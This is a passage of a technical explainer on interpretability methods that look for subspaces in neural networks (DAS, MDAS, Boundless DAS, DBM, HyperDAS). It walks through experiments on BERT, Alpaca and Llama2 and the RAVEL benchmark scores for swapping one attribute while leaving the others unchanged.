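The two equality programs fit the network, but the identity program doesn't. The large gap between DAS and the neuron searches suggests that the network spreads each equality over many neurons. To test whether the subspace for left equality merely stored the objects, Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within the subspace to swap the first object's identity. IIA stayed at 0.50 to 0.51. By this layer, the network seems to store whether two objects match, but in a form from which the objects themselves can no longer be recovered.

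The score of 1.00 came from a layer of 16 neurons with 8 dimensions for each equality, so the two subspaces together filled the layer and excluded nothing. The result with 2 dimensions for each is more informative, because three quarters of the layer then stayed as it was in the base, and IIA was still 0.97. The results also depended heavily on the layer. In the second layer, no setting scored above 0.67 for both equalities, and in the third, DAS did no better than chance.

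Brute force was faster in this experiment. It took 31 seconds to test 32 groups of neurons, while DAS took 502 seconds. But testing every way to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would have taken about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, and would still have left out directions that combine neurons.

### An entailment variable that was really two words

The other experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "He is in a taxi" entails "He is in a car", but not the other way round. Negation reverses this, so "He is not in a car" entails "He is not in a taxi". About half of the examples contain a negation.

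The natural causal model has two variables. One records whether the first word entails the second, and the other records whether there is a negation, which reverses the answer. Geiger and colleagues looked for both in the activation at a special marker at the start of BERT's input, because BERT computes its final classification from that position. Rotating a whole sentence's activations at once would have needed a matrix with about 15.4 billion entries.

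At layer 9 of 12, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00 using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, and 0.96 using 64 for each. At layer 7, IIA was at most 0.67, so the subspace for both variables appears to form between layers 7 and 9. For the entailment variable alone, IIA at layer 9 was 1.00 at every subspace size tested. The nearest assignment of whole neurons to variables did no better than chance.

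Despite these numbers, Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT's entailment subspace represents each of the two words rather than the relation between them. They ran the test that had failed for equality, training a second rotation inside the subspace to swap the identity of a word, and this time it succeeded, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98.

The first test couldn't detect this. Suppose the base contains the pair taxi and car, and the source contains car and taxi. If the subspace stores the two words, the swap copies both into the base run, later layers compare them, and the answer changes just as if the swap had carried a single value for "entails". The causal model was correct at the level at which it was stated, but "entailment" was the wrong name for what the subspace contained. A subspace can therefore reach an IIA of 100% while storing the information used to compute a concept rather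 than the concept itself. To rule that out, one has to test for that information separately, as Geiger and colleagues did.

### How far to trust a high score

Each score in both experiments is the best of three runs and was measured on training pairs. (Geiger and colleagues plotted the accuracy on unseen pairs separately.) Training scores are weaker evidence when the rotation has many entries relative to the number of pairs, because it could memorize them. In the equality task, the 32 × 32 rotation has 1,024 entries and was trained on 640,000 pairs, so it could hardly have memorized them. In the BERT experiment, the rotation has about 590,000 entries and was trained on 10,000 to 24,000 pairs, so a perfect training score is weaker evidence, particularly for word identities, where a test on new words might give a different result.

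Reporting the best run is easier to defend. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Interpretability at Scale* that the aim is to find the best alignment that exists, and that gradient descent can get stuck before reaching it, so the best run is the closest estimate. This is reasonable if researchers choose the run using one set of pairs and report its score on another. Otherwise, some of the best run's advantage may be luck.

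A harsher test is to run DAS on a network with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned the task, so any structure that DAS finds there is accidental. When Geiger and colleagues did this, IIA rose with the size of the hidden layer. A larger layer gives the rotation more directions to choose from, and some will happen to push the output toward the right answer. This is a worry for large language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

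Wu and colleagues looked into this with a model of 7 billion parameters. They studied Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, on questions about prices. The prompt asks the model to say yes only if an item costs between, for instance, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gives an amount. Alpaca answers 85% of these correctly. They compared four causal models:

- One has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound.
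- Another has this variable and a second one for whether the amount is below the upper bound.
- Another computes the midpoint of the range and measures the distance to it.
- The last stores the range as a single unit.

Suppose the base question is whether 1.00 lies between 2.00 and 6.00, and the source question is whether 5.00 lies between 3.00 and 7.00. The lower-bound variable records whether the amount is above its lower bound, so it is false for the base and true for the source. Replacing the base value with the source value changes the program's output from no to yes, because 1.00 is also below 6.00. The best IIA was 0.90 for the lower bound alone and 0.86 for both bounds, compared with 0.70 for the midpoint and 0.72 for the stored range.

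Even a poor hypothesis thus scored 0.70. When a random rotation replaced the learned one, IIA at one of the best locations fell from 0.83 to 0.53 for the two-bounds program. The midpoint and stored-range programs got about 0.60 with a random rotation, so most of their apparent success came from the mix of answers in the test pairs.

When Wu and colleagues ran the same training on a randomly initialized LLaMA-7B, which got almost none of the questions right, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The learned subspaces made the random model output "yes" or "no" without making it choose correctly between them. DAS could also find a subspace that made it output "dog" or "give" instead.

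Alpaca and the random model gave different results when the researchers kept the learned rotation and changed the prompts. For Alpaca, they trained the rotation on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instructions and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Alpaca's own accuracy was 0.84 in both cases. For the random model, IIA dropped to 0 on all these checks, and also when they applied the rotation to a second random model. Transfer to new prompts is thus much better evidence that a model stores the concept than the score on pairs like those in training.

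More recent work includes such controls from the start. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) looks for subspaces that determine a model's preferred answer. It compares each learned subspace on held-out pairs with five random subspaces of the same size. It also swaps everything except the learned subspace, which should have little effect if the subspace holds what the model uses.

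A held-out test can also expose a failure. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in written addition, the 1 that passes from one column to the next, in two versions of a language model. The researchers trained on 1,024 pairs, used another 256 to choose among three random starts, and tested on 64 more. The swap produced the exact expected answer in 1 of the 64 test cases for one version and 8 for the other. The learned subspaces covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions, so they were unlikely to be too small. The model may not store the carry at that location in a form that a rotation can isolate, but 1,024 pairs are also very few for training a rotation with 16.8 million entries. The result can't distinguish these two explanations.

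An intermediate score can be more informative than a very high or very low one. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trained 16-dimensional subspaces for two steps a transformer uses to solve algebra problems. The subspace for one step scored 99.9%. The subspace for the other step, eliminating candidate answers, levelled off at about 75% however long training ran. When the researchers left out problems that included identity facts (such as that multiplying by 1 changes nothing), the score quickly became almost perfect. The transformer seems to handle identity facts in a different way, so the score fell short because the causal model covered too many cases.

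### What each method demands

Training a probe requires activations and a label for each one. Researchers can train a probe for any concept they can label, whether or not the network uses it.

DAS needs a behavior that depends on the concept, because otherwise there is no counterfactual label. In the tense experiment of Ravichander and colleagues, a probe could decode tense from networks whose task didn't require it. DAS would have nothing to train on there, since changing the tense should never change the answer. The network must also be reasonably good at the task. If it answers 15% of ordinary questions wrongly, many swaps will fail for reasons unrelated to the subspace. This limit isn't strict, because the two-bounds program still reached an IIA of up to 0.71 on questions that Alpaca got wrong. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was using the same mechanism and narrowly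 missing the right output.

DAS also needs a hypothesis about at least part of how the network computes its answer, and a way to generate pairs from that hypothesis. It can therefore only test programs that somebody has thought of. Grant and colleagues found a running count in recurrent networks, which carry everything they remember in one activation. Shallow transformers solved the same task by recomputing the total from the input tokens at each step, so a search for a running count in them would fail even though they count correctly.

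DAS needs gradients through the layers above the swap at every training step, and it assumes that a rotation can separate the variable from the rest of the activation. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a network could store a concept in a curved, nonlinear form, which a more general invertible map might fit better. Restricting the search to rotations is also useful, because later work proved that sufficiently flexible maps can fit almost any causal model to almost any network. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search doesn't prove the structure is absent, because the right program may not have been among the hypotheses, or the network may store its variables in a form that no rotation can separate.

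## Variants that isolate one attribute or choose the subspace's size

A DAS subspace can also score well when swapping it changes too much. If every training prompt asks for a city's country, the loss depends only on how likely the network is to name the source's country after the swap, so it doesn't penalize a subspace that also carries over the language. In the two-neuron example, pairs whose answer should stay the same kept the direction from turning too far. Plain DAS, as Huang and colleagues ran it on RAVEL, trains without such pairs.

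### Why a leaky direction can have a lower loss

The three-number activation from the section on probes shows that a leaky direction can even beat the correct one. The network answers country questions from the sign of h1 and language questions from the sign of h2. (The unused copy, h3, plays no part here.) The base is −1 in both numbers and the source is +1 in both. A direction at an angle θ to the h1 axis is (cos θ, sin θ), and the source extends 2(cos θ + sin θ) units further along it than the base. A swap along this direction therefore has these effects:

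shift in h1 = 2(cos θ + sin θ) cos θ = 1 + cos 2θ + sin 2θ

shift in h2 = 2(cos θ + sin θ) sin θ = 1 − cos 2θ + sin 2θ

| Angle θ | Shift in h1 | Shift in h2 | h1 shift minus h2 shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 10° | 2.28 | 0.40 | 1.88 |
| 22.5° | 2.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 45° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

If the objective is to push h1 as far as possible, the best direction lies at 22.5 degrees. Swapping along it moves h1 by 2.41, more than the natural difference of 2, because the swap also adds part of the language difference to h1. It also moves h2 from −1 to 0, the boundary between the two languages. Cross-entropy creates the same incentive, because it keeps falling as the expected answer becomes more probable, even after the answer has flipped. Real subspaces overshoot too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that DAS trained with cross-entropy often produces the expected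 answer more reliably than swapping the whole activation does.

Subtracting the shift in h2 from the objective solves the problem. The difference between the two shifts is 2 cos 2θ, which is largest at 0 degrees, where the direction is h1 alone.

The size of the tilt depends on the pairs. If country and language agree in 90% of cities, as in Case 1, and training uses random pairs that differ in country, the best angle for the average shift in h1 is about 19 degrees. If the data are balanced, the source's language is as likely to push h1 the wrong way as the right way, and the best angle is 0. But researchers can't balance every pair of attributes. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so two real cities can't share a country but differ in continent.

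### Multi-task DAS

Huang and colleagues therefore added the missing penalty to the loss. Multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS) learns the same kind of subspace as DAS, but minimizes

loss = Cause loss for the target attribute + average of the Iso losses for the other attributes

Each term is a cross-entropy, and the terms differ in which attribute completes the base prompt. For example, the target attribute could be the continent and the source prompt could be "Tokyo is a large city".

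- For the Cause term, the base asks for the target attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of". The label is the source's value, "Asia".
- For an Iso term, the base asks for some other attribute, as in "People in Paris speak". The label is the base's own value, "French".

The subspace is the same in both cases. Cities have six attributes, so there are five Iso terms. Each has a weight of one fifth, so together they count as much as the Cause term. In the example with h1 and h2, the Iso term penalizes a shift in h2.

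MDAS needs more supervision than DAS, because the researcher has to supply prompts and correct answers for every attribute that the swap should leave alone. It doesn't protect attributes the researcher leaves out, such as a city's population. Both methods train quickly, taking about 50 seconds per 1,000 pairs for a 128-dimensional subspace on a single graphics card. Huang and colleagues had to repeat the training for four sizes (32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions) and choose among them using separate data. One of the two larger sizes was best for most attributes.

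The extra term raised the average RAVEL score on entities outside the training set from 56.5 to 60.1, but it can also produce a subspace that has almost no effect when swapped. On verbs outside the training data, swapping the DAS subspace for past tense changed the past tense in 92.0% of trials but left the other attributes unchanged in only 11.9%. For MDAS, the figures were 1.2% and 88.4%, so a swap with no effect would have done about as well. Both methods probably fail here because a verb's past tense, pronunciation and singular form all depend on which verb it is. Swapping a subspace that identifies the verb therefore changes all of them, while swapping one that doesn't can't produce the new past tense.

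### Learning the size of the subspace

MDAS still requires the researcher to choose k, the subspace's size. Testing every k from 1 to 1,024 for an activation with 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 training runs. In Boundless DAS, Wu and colleagues replaced k with a boundary that gradient descent can move continuously.

Boundless DAS learns a full rotation R of the activation together with the boundaries. A variable takes up the coordinates of the rotated activation between a lower boundary b₁ and an upper boundary b₂. The method computes a weight, or mask, for each coordinate i:

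M(i) = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the mask is close to 1 well inside the boundaries and close to 0 well outside them. The swap then mixes the two activations in proportion to the mask:

new activation = R⁻¹[(1 − M) ∘ R·base + M ∘ R·source]

Here ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The temperature β sets how sharp the boundaries are. Suppose the boundaries lie at 0 and 300. With β = 50, coordinate 250 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 350 takes 27%, so a small move of the upper boundary changes the result slightly, which gives training a gradient. With β = 5, the two weights are above 99.9% and below 0.1%. Training lowers β gradually, and for evaluation Wu and colleagues round each weight to 0 or 1, so the final test is an ordinary swap.

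The loss discourages subspaces that are too small to carry the variable. It also discourages ones that are too large, because they bring along other information from the source, which can make the network give the source's answer when the causal model predicts a different one.

In Alpaca, each variable needed only 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions. In some of the 100 training runs that Wu and colleagues sampled, the subspace shrank to nothing. In the successful runs, IIA rose quickly and then held steady while the subspace kept shrinking. IIA was high shortly after the price in the prompt, at around layer 10, and high again at the last token in later layers, but lower at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model compares the price with the limits near the price's position in the prompt and later copies the result to the last token.

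Boundless DAS needs the same supervision as DAS, and it removes the search over subspace sizes but not over layers and tokens. Its rotation has 16.8 million entries for a model like Alpaca, 32 times as many as are needed to define a 128-dimensional subspace, which gives it more freedom to fit accidental structure. For simplicity, Wu and colleagues also made all variables in a causal model the same size, so the learned boundaries can't show that one variable needs more dimensions than another. The loss has no Iso term, so it discourages changes to another attribute only if the causal model and the training pairs include that attribute.

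Letting the method choose the subspace's size doesn't guarantee success. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used Boundless DAS to search for the carry in written addition, and the search failed. Copying whole activations at layer 27, at the eight tokens before the relevant digit, never produced the expected answer in 64 test pairs, so the problem may have been the location or the assumed causal model rather than the size of the subspace.

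### Selecting neurons instead of directions

Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which neurons to swap, without learning a rotation. It assigns each neuron a trainable number m and swaps the fraction σ(m/T) of its activation, where σ is the sigmoid function and T is a temperature that falls during training from 0.01 to 0.0000001. By the end, the method copies almost every neuron entirely from the base or entirely from the source. The loss is the cross-entropy for the counterfactual label plus a penalty on the size of the m values to keep the selection small.

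DBM learns 4,096 values to mask a 4,096-number activation, while DAS learns about 524,000 for a 128-dimensional subspace. DBM uses the same pairs and labels as DAS, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments it took about 35 seconds per 1,000 pairs, compared with 50 for DAS. Its multi-task version (MDBM) adds the Iso terms and usually worked better without the size penalty. Huang and colleagues explain that the Iso terms already favor a small selection, because selecting a neuron that carries another attribute raises the loss.

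DBM can't tilt a direction to pick up another attribute, so it would do well on the activation with h1 and h2, where each concept has its own entry. But it can't isolate a concept that lies along a combination of neurons. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, DBM could get at most 30 of 32 swaps right, the same as raw neurons. This limitation probably matters more in language models. On RAVEL's unseen entities, MDBM scored 53.7 and MDAS scored 60.1.

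### HyperDAS: a second network that chooses the tokens

All these methods swap at a token that the researcher picks, usually the last token of the entity's name. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to make this choice, along with the choice of subspace. A network that produces the settings for another computation is called a hypernetwork. This one is a transformer with eight blocks, and it works as follows:

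1. It reads a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and attends to the language model's activations on the base and the source.
2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, as well as the option of leaving the base token alone.
3. It produces a vector v and uses it to reflect a shared set of directions into a new set for this concept. The reflection is the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), which keeps the directions at right angles.
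4. It swaps the resulting subspace between the paired tokens.

During training the pairings are soft, so a base token can receive a weighted mixture of several source activations. In testing, each base token pairs with at most one source token, and each source token with at most one base token. Training uses the same Cause and Iso examples as MDAS.

On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS reached an average RAVEL score of 84.7 across the five types of entity, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. A single hypernetwork for all five types scored 80.7. Training HyperDAS to isolate a city's country took about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS. HyperDAS needs less memory when there are many attributes, because one hypernetwork can serve all of them. For RAVEL's 23 attributes, it needs 68 gigabytes, compared with 110 for MDAS. The test prompts were new, but most of the entities also appeared in training, so the gain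 doesn't show how well HyperDAS would do on new entities. This matters most for verbs, where HyperDAS changed the target in 93.0% of cases, because MDAS had nearly always failed on unseen verbs in the earlier test.

Sun and colleagues worry that a method this powerful might inject new information into the model instead of revealing what is already there, and they found ways it could score well without locating the attribute. For example, suppose the base is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the description specifies the latitude. The hypernetwork could detect that the prompt is about a different attribute and skip the swap, which would give a perfect Iso result. Sun and colleagues therefore hide the mention of the attribute and every token after it from the hypernetwork.

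The hypernetwork could also exploit the soft pairings. Without a penalty on pairing one source token with many base tokens, it copied the last token of the entity's name to most of the base sentence. When the penalty was too strong, it blended many activations into one. In an experiment on occupations, every version scored about 94% with the soft pairings used in training, but the versions with no penalty or too strong a penalty failed when the pairings had to be one-to-one.

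For names of three tokens, HyperDAS read from the last token in at least 95% of cases and mostly wrote to the one before it, although a concept with one location should be read and written in the same place. A symmetric version, which treats base and source alike, mostly used the last token for both. It scored 76.9 on average, hardly better than MDAS, and nearly all of the drop from the original HyperDAS came from verbs. On cities, it scored 83.9, slightly above the original's 82.4 and well above MDAS's 66.9. So the gain over MDAS on cities doesn't depend on reading and writing in different places. On verbs it apparently does, and injection is the greater concern there.

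HyperDAS works at one layer at a time. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) extends DAS and MDAS to several neighboring layers, with a separate subspace for each layer and one shared loss. A swap at a lower layer changes the activation that the next swap receives, so the subspaces have to be trained together. This could help if the model spreads an attribute over several layers, but each added layer also gives training more ways to produce the desired answer.

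### Matching distributions instead of labels

Training towards a fixed label can penalize a swap that worked. After "New York is in the country of", a model might reasonably continue with "the United States", "America" or "the U.S.", but DAS trains towards only one of them. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) describes Concept DAS, which compares probabilities instead. It learns a subspace for which the model's output distribution after the swap is close to the one the model gives on the source without a swap. The difference is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The method still needs pairs and an expected answer along which to compare the distributions, but the target probabilities come from the model itself.

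This fails when the expected answer is unlikely on the source. For example, the base might be a multiple-choice question with options labeled A to D and C correct, and the source the same question with its options reordered and relabeled E to H and F correct. If the causal model has a variable for the position of the correct answer, swapping it should move the answer from the third option to the second, B. But B isn't an option in the source, so the model gives it almost no probability there, and the target distribution contains almost no information about the right answer. DAS doesn't have this problem, because its label, B, comes from the causal model.

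Bao tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). The table gives the IIA in percent, averaged over all layers. The figures for DAS and the whole-activation swap come from earlier published results.

| Task | Variable | Concept DAS | DAS | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | letter of the answer | 89 | 95 | 61 |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | position of the answer | 63 | 77 | 44 |
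| Multiple choice (ARC) | letter of the answer | 93 | 88 | 63 |
| Multiple choice (ARC) | position of the answer | 42 | 76 | 43 |
| Two-digit addition | carry | 27 | 31 | 29 |

Concept DAS is competitive with DAS when the variable is the output itself, but does worse when the variable is the position of the answer. On the carry, neither method does much better than swapping everything. Bao first presented Concept DAS as an improvement on DAS for finding causal variables, but after discussions with reviewers reclassified it as a method for steering, which means changing a model's output in a desired direction.

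### Finding subspaces without a causal model

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) divides the entire activation space into orthogonal subspaces. Its method, neighbor distance minimization, uses only a collection of activations, without labels, pairs or a causal model.

The method relies on the fact that many values exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", it can't also be "a". For example, an activation might have three numbers, where the first two hold a variable with three possible values, each with its own direction, and the third holds another variable. When the activations are projected onto the plane of the first two numbers, they fall on three lines, so each has a close neighbor. On a plane that mixes the two variables, they spread out and their nearest neighbors are farther away. The method therefore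 looks for a rotation that minimizes the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbor within each subspace, summed over all the subspaces.

To set the sizes, it begins with many small subspaces of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much one reveals about another. It merges subspaces whose mutual information exceeds a threshold and continues training until no such pair remains. In the earlier example, h1 and h3 both hold the country and would probably end up in one subspace, with the language in another. Swapping the country's subspace would then change the country fully. But if country and language agreed in 90% of the data, the method might merge all three numbers, because it can't distinguish a correlation in the data from a single variable in the model.

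Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using tasks whose workings inside the model were known from earlier research. They swapped each subspace and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few of them, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the effect is spread evenly and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for all of it. The average over five tests was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. They consider a score above 0.6 satisfactory. The comparison slightly favors the method because they report its results with the settings that did best on these tests.

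In the larger model Qwen2.5-1.5B, they looked for subspaces that control whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt. When the prompt claims that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, the model can repeat "Literature" or recall "Physics". On prompts like this, it gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace (out of 1,536 dimensions) with those from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100%, because the model had nothing to recall. When the source prompt differed only in the first mention of the name, which disrupts copying from the text, swapping the same subspace did not change the rate of recalled answers. Swapping a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only the copying.

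The researcher doesn't need to supply labels, but has to work out afterwards what each subspace means by examining the inputs that produce similar activations in it. Huang and Hahn found that the meaning was usually consistent but sometimes depended on the context, and they could not clearly interpret some small subspaces. Subspaces start at 32 dimensions and can only grow, so a variable with few values, such as positive or negative sentiment, may share its subspace with something else. The method also assumes that the meaningful subspaces are at right angles to each other. Huang and Hahn expect that larger models would need much more computing power.

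## The RAVEL benchmark: changing one attribute without changing the others

To measure leakage, a researcher needs entities that each have several attributes with known values, so that one attribute can change while the rest are checked. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) supplies such entities, and Huang and colleagues used it to compare probes, sparse autoencoders and DAS. The scores below, which they published in August 2024, cover one model from 2023, Llama2-7B, and the versions of each method that existed at the time.

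### Entities, prompts and splits

RAVEL has five entity types and 23 attributes. The last two columns show the part of the dataset that Huang and colleagues kept for Llama2-7B and the model's accuracy on it.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities / templates | Kept for Llama2-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 / 150 | 800 / 90 | 97.1% |
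| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 / 100 | 600 / 60 | 94.3% |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form | 986 / 60 | 600 / 40 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | biological category, color, size, texture | 563 / 60 | 400 / 40 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 / 50 | 400 / 30 | 96.4% |

A template is a sentence with a gap for the entity's name. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* gives the template "%s is a city in the country of", where "%s" marks the gap. It also gives a sample record for Seattle, with its continent (North America), country (United States), language (English), latitude (48), longitude (−122) and time zone (America/Los_Angeles).

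Some attributes are closely tied to others. Country is linked to continent, and a city's time zone makes its country easier to guess. Latitude and longitude are less closely related, but both are numbers.

RAVEL uses two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt mentions the entity and calls for one attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts begin with worked examples, and some are fragments of JSON, a data format, because the model may have learned facts about cities from such records. An entity prompt is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the entity without calling for any attribute. The base is always an attribute prompt, but the source can be either kind, so a subspace for the continent has to work even when the source sentence is about something else.

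Llama2-7B processes text from left to right. In "Paris is in the continent of", the activation at "Paris" therefore can't depend on the question, unless earlier text reveals it, such as worked examples or a list of possible answers.

Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways. In the first, they use half of the entities for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for the final test, with the same templates throughout. This shows whether a subspace found with some cities also works for others. In the second, they split the templates in the same proportions and keep the entities fixed, which shows whether the subspace depends on the wording. Neither test combines new entities with new wording.

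RAVEL keeps the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate, because the aim was to explain how the model gets answers right. The researchers accepted latitudes and longitudes within 2 degrees of the true value and allowed variations in how pronunciation was transcribed. Definitions and duties have no single right wording, so the researchers checked by hand whether those answers were sensible. The results therefore concern facts the model knows well and might differ for facts it recalls less reliably.

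### Scoring a swap

Let M(b ← s) be the model's answer to the base prompt b after a swap from the source prompt s. Let A(E) be the value of attribute A for entity E, and let 1{…} equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For a subspace that is supposed to hold attribute A, the three scores are:

Cause(A) = average of 1{M(b ← s) = A(source)}, where b calls for A

Iso(A) = average over all other attributes B of the average of 1{M(b ← s) = B(base)}, where b calls for B

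Disentangle(A) = (Cause(A) + Iso(A)) / 2

Suppose the base entity is Paris, the source is "Tokyo is a large city", and the subspace is meant to hold the continent. The table compares an imperfect subspace with two trivial cases: an empty subspace, which transfers nothing, and an idealized swap of the whole activation, which transfers everything.

| Prompt about Paris calls for | Right answer after the swap | Imperfect subspace | Nothing swapped | Everything swapped |
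|---|---|---|---|---|
| continent | Asia | Asia | Europe | Asia |
| country | France | France | France | Japan |
| language | French | French | French | Japanese |
| latitude | 49 | 49 | 49 | 36 |
| longitude | 2 | 2 | 2 | 140 |
| time zone | Europe/Paris | Asia/Tokyo | Europe/Paris | Asia/Tokyo |
| **Cause** | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Iso** | | 4/5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Disentangle** | | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The imperfect subspace loses a fifth of its Iso score because swapping it also changes the time zone. The two trivial swaps fail in opposite ways but get the same Disentangle score, so it helps to look at Cause and Iso separately.

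The actual scores average thousands of such swaps (about 15,000 test examples for new cities and 33,000 for new templates). Each entity type's score is the mean over its attributes, and the headline score is the mean over the five types, so verbs count as much as cities. Huang and colleagues point out that perfect Cause and Iso scores may be impossible for some attributes, because the model may not store them separately. A score well below 100 may therefore be due partly to the model and not only to the method.

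### Putting different methods into the same swap

PCA, probes, SAEs and DAS produce different kinds of output, so Huang and colleagues expressed each method as a map that converts the activation to new coordinates and back, plus a choice of which coordinates to swap. All the methods worked on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types. The researchers chose each method's settings, such as the number of coordinates, by the Disentangle score on validation data, then ran the final test once.

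Huang and colleagues used RLAP, the adversarial method described earlier, as the probe and put its learned subspace directly into the swap formula. They tried the same four subspace sizes as for DAS. When an attribute had very many possible values, they trained the probe to predict only the first token of the answer. They did not include an ordinary classifier's weight vectors in the comparison, so RAVEL's score for probes is little evidence of how well swapping along those vectors would work.

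Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, in order, without using labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also trains without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. Huang and colleagues trained their own SAEs with 16,384 features, four times the size of the activation, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. This was a small effort compared with that of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who trained each SAE in *SAEBench* on 500 million tokens.

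PCA and SAEs don't identify which of their features hold the country, so Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and swapped the features whose weight exceeded a threshold. Both unsupervised methods therefore relied on a kind of probe, which could pick a feature that is only correlated with the country or that the model doesn't use. Karvonen and colleagues instead chose the SAE features by training a mask on the Cause and Iso examples, so their RAVEL scores are not directly comparable with the ones here.

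An SAE also never rebuilds the activation exactly, so the swap can damage the model's answers even if no feature changes. This damage seems to have been small. When the SAE swap targeted the size of physical objects, it left the other attributes unchanged in 95.0% of trials, about as often as the unaltered model answers correctly. The figure for the longitude of cities was 93.3%.

DBM, DAS and their multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, work as described in the previous section.

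### The scores

| Method | What its training or selection used | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | attribute labels, to select features | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | attribute labels, to select features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | counterfactual labels | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | counterfactual labels | 56.5 | 57.3 |
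| MDBM | counterfactual labels for all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | counterfactual labels for all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS is best in both tests, and the methods trained on swaps mostly do better than the others. But the scores are misleading without a baseline, because an empty swap would probably average about 48. It leaves the model's answers unchanged, and about 95% of those are right, so its Iso score would be about 95. Its Cause score would be near zero if the base and source differ in the target attribute. The test pairs seem to be chosen that way, because a DBM swap that hardly changed anything (an Iso of 98.0 for object size) had a Cause of only 2.0. Objects have just four size values, so random pairs would often have matched and given a higher Cause.

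On new entities, the SAE and RLAP score at that level, and PCA and the whole-activation swap score well below it. RAVEL's published table has no row for an empty swap, but Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) added one when they ran part of the benchmark on a smaller model in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*.

A method can score near 48 by changing almost nothing or by changing almost everything. The SAE swap did almost nothing for a city's language (Cause 5.0, Iso 91.8) but replaced almost everything for the past tense of verbs (Cause 87.3, Iso 15.4). PCA was close to a whole-activation swap throughout. Under every setting Huang and colleagues tried, its selected features were mostly the first principal components, and for most attributes swapping the largest number of them gave the best result.

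More generally, swapping more dimensions raised Cause and lowered Iso. Unlike the other methods, MDAS needed only about 4% of the activation's dimensions to reach a high Disentangle score.

MDAS's lead over DAS varied by type of entity. On new entities, MDAS was ahead by 11.3 points on cities (73.4 against 62.1), 5.3 on Nobel laureates and 4.2 on occupations. The two were level on physical objects, and DAS was ahead by 2.3 on verbs. Cities account for more than half of MDAS's overall advantage, so a different choice of entities could easily have changed the average.

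### Reading a country and swapping it

Huang and colleagues' linear classifiers predicted the correct country for 78% of new cities. The table shows the results of using each method to swap the country of new cities.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 58.6 | 36.3 | 47 |
| SAE | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55 |
| RLAP | 55.8 | 38.2 | 47 |
| DBM | 70.6 | 44.8 | 58 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57 |
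| MDBM | 73.0 | 58.6 | 66 |
| MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74 |

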